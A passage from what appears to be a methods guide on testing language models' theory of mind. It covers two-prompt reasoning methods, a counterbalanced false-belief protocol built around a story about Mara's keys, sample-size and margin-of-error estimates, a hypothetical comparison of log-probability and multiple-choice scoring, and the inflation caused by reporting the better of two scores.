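| GPT-4o | BigTOM | 88.6 | 90.2 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4o | ToMi | 80.2 | 83.3 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | FANToM | 52.5 | 76.8 | 91.5 |

PICTURE uses two prompts. The first instructs the model to work out what the character does and does not know, and then to think step by step. The second instructs it to answer the original question from that reasoning. A PICTURE score therefore shows what the model can do when told to track the character's knowledge, so it should appear alongside the ordinary CoT score.

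Asking for the reasoning in one prompt and the final answer in a second lets the model reason without a prescribed format. Jeon and Lee argue that strict formats can make reasoning worse. One earlier method requires part of the reasoning in a fixed data format, and with it Llama 2 7B failed to produce valid output for over 95% of the questions. But the second prompt can introduce errors, since the model answers the question again instead of copying its conclusion. Researchers can check for these errors by manually comparing a sample of extracted answers with the reasoning.

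None of the models in these two comparisons was trained to reason before answering. The results of de Haan and colleagues are more relevant to models that were, and they show that Claude did better on altered stories with reasoning than without it. The 2024 finding is therefore no reason to leave out CoT-probing for newer models, although reasoning does not correct every kind of error.

### A protocol for the Mara story

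The story needs a second object so that either location can come first. One false-belief version is:

> Mara puts her keys in the drawer and takes a pen from the jar. She leaves the room. While she is away, Tom moves the keys from the drawer to the jar. Mara comes back.

The other version reverses the order of the locations:

> Mara takes a pen from the jar and puts her keys in the drawer. She leaves the room. While she is away, Tom moves the keys from the drawer to the jar. Mara comes back.

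In the two true-belief controls, Tom moves the keys in front of Mara before she leaves. Each of the four stories has a belief question, a reality question and a memory question. For MC-probing, each question appears with its options in both orders.

| Method | Knowledge states | Mention orders | Questions | Option orders | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-probing | 2 | 2 | 3 | – | 12 |
| MC-probing | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
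| Total | | | | | 36 |

CoT-probing with the same options adds 24 prompts, for a total of 60, not counting repeated runs. Reversing the locations shows whether order matters, but not whether the first or the last mention causes the effect. Separating the two requires four versions of each story, as in Trott and colleagues' design.

Both methods should use the same question, so that a change of wording does not cause part of the difference between them. For LM-probing, the prompt can end with "Answer: the", after which the researcher compares "drawer" and "jar". Before running the test, the researcher should write down:

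- how to calculate the LM score, including any correction for length or prior preference, and how to treat ties
- how a program will find the chosen letter, and how invalid answers count
- whether to score the two option orders separately or average them first
- how many runs a reasoning model gets, and how to count a reply that reaches the length limit before giving an answer
- which figure is the main result.

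One scenario is far too few to estimate accuracy. Fifty scenarios of this kind give 1,800 prompts, including 200 belief questions for LM-probing and 400 for MC-probing. The versions of a scenario share most of their text, so the answers to them are not independent. At an accuracy of 75%, 200 independent answers would give a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. If the model always answered either all versions of a scenario correctly or all of them incorrectly, the margin would be 12 points. The analysis should therefore treat the scenario as the unit, for example by resampling whole scenarios.

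### A results table

Suppose a model gives the following results on the 50 scenarios. Invalid answers count as wrong. The last column shows how often an MC reply names the same location as the LM answer for the same story and question.

| Questions | LM accuracy | MC accuracy | Invalid MC answers | Same location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, false-belief stories | 84% | 62% | 12% | 63% |
| Belief, true-belief controls | 72% | 78% | 2% | 85% |
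| All belief questions | 78% | 70% | 7% | 74% |
| Reality and memory | 96% | 94% | 1% | 92% |

LM and MC accuracy differ by 8 points overall, but by 22 points on false-belief stories. Invalid answers can explain only part of the 22-point gap. Even if all of them had been correct, MC accuracy on these stories would have been 74%, still 10 points below LM accuracy. Given the reality and memory scores, general trouble with the labelled format is unlikely to explain the rest.

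The agreement column also shows that the methods differ on individual items more than the overall scores suggest. For LM-probing, the researcher should also report the average log-odds for false-belief stories and controls, since accuracy doesn't show how sensitive the model is to a character's knowledge state. Publishing the individual answers would let others apply a different scoring rule.

### Reporting only the better score

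The rule in *OLMES* for base models is to run each test both with labelled options and by scoring the answer text, then report the higher score. This avoids penalising a model for a format that doesn't suit it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school-science questions, the weakest 8 of 15 models were close to chance with labelled options but did better with text scoring. Llama 3 70B, by contrast, scored 93.7% with labelled options and 69.0% with text scoring. OLMo 7B began to manage the labelled format only after about 400 billion tokens of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, follows the same rule.

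The rule makes models harder to compare, because scores in the same column can come from different methods. For SocialIQa, *OLMES* reports labelled scores for six models and text scores for the other nine. It marks the method used for each score, but a reader can't tell how much of the difference between a labelled score and a text score comes from the method.

*Models Know Models Best* objects that choosing the better format for a whole dataset records the gap without explaining it. It proposes using a small, separate classifier, trained on the formats that language models handle best, to choose a format for each question. This raised accuracy, whereas rules written by people often lowered it. But the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer as well as the question and options, so its choice of format can depend on information the model being tested isn't given.

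Reporting the higher of the two scores also inflates the result, though chance adds little with only two methods. For a model that guesses, the higher of two independent scores averages about 53% on 100 two-option items and 51% on 1,000.

Bias can have a much larger effect if the researcher picks the better method separately for each kind of story. In the table above, combining the LM score for false-belief stories (84%) with the MC score for controls (78%) gives an average of 81%, which is higher than either method's result alone. In the extreme case, a model always names the start location under LM-probing and the end location under MC-probing. It scores 50% under each method, but 100% if the researcher picks the better score for each kind of story.

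A safer rule is to choose the method without looking at the belief scores. If a model scores close to chance on reality and memory questions in the labelled format but answers them well under LM-probing, the labelled format is unsuitable for it, and LM-probing should provide the main result. In the example, the model does well on these questions with both methods, so the researcher should report both belief scores, 78% and 70%.
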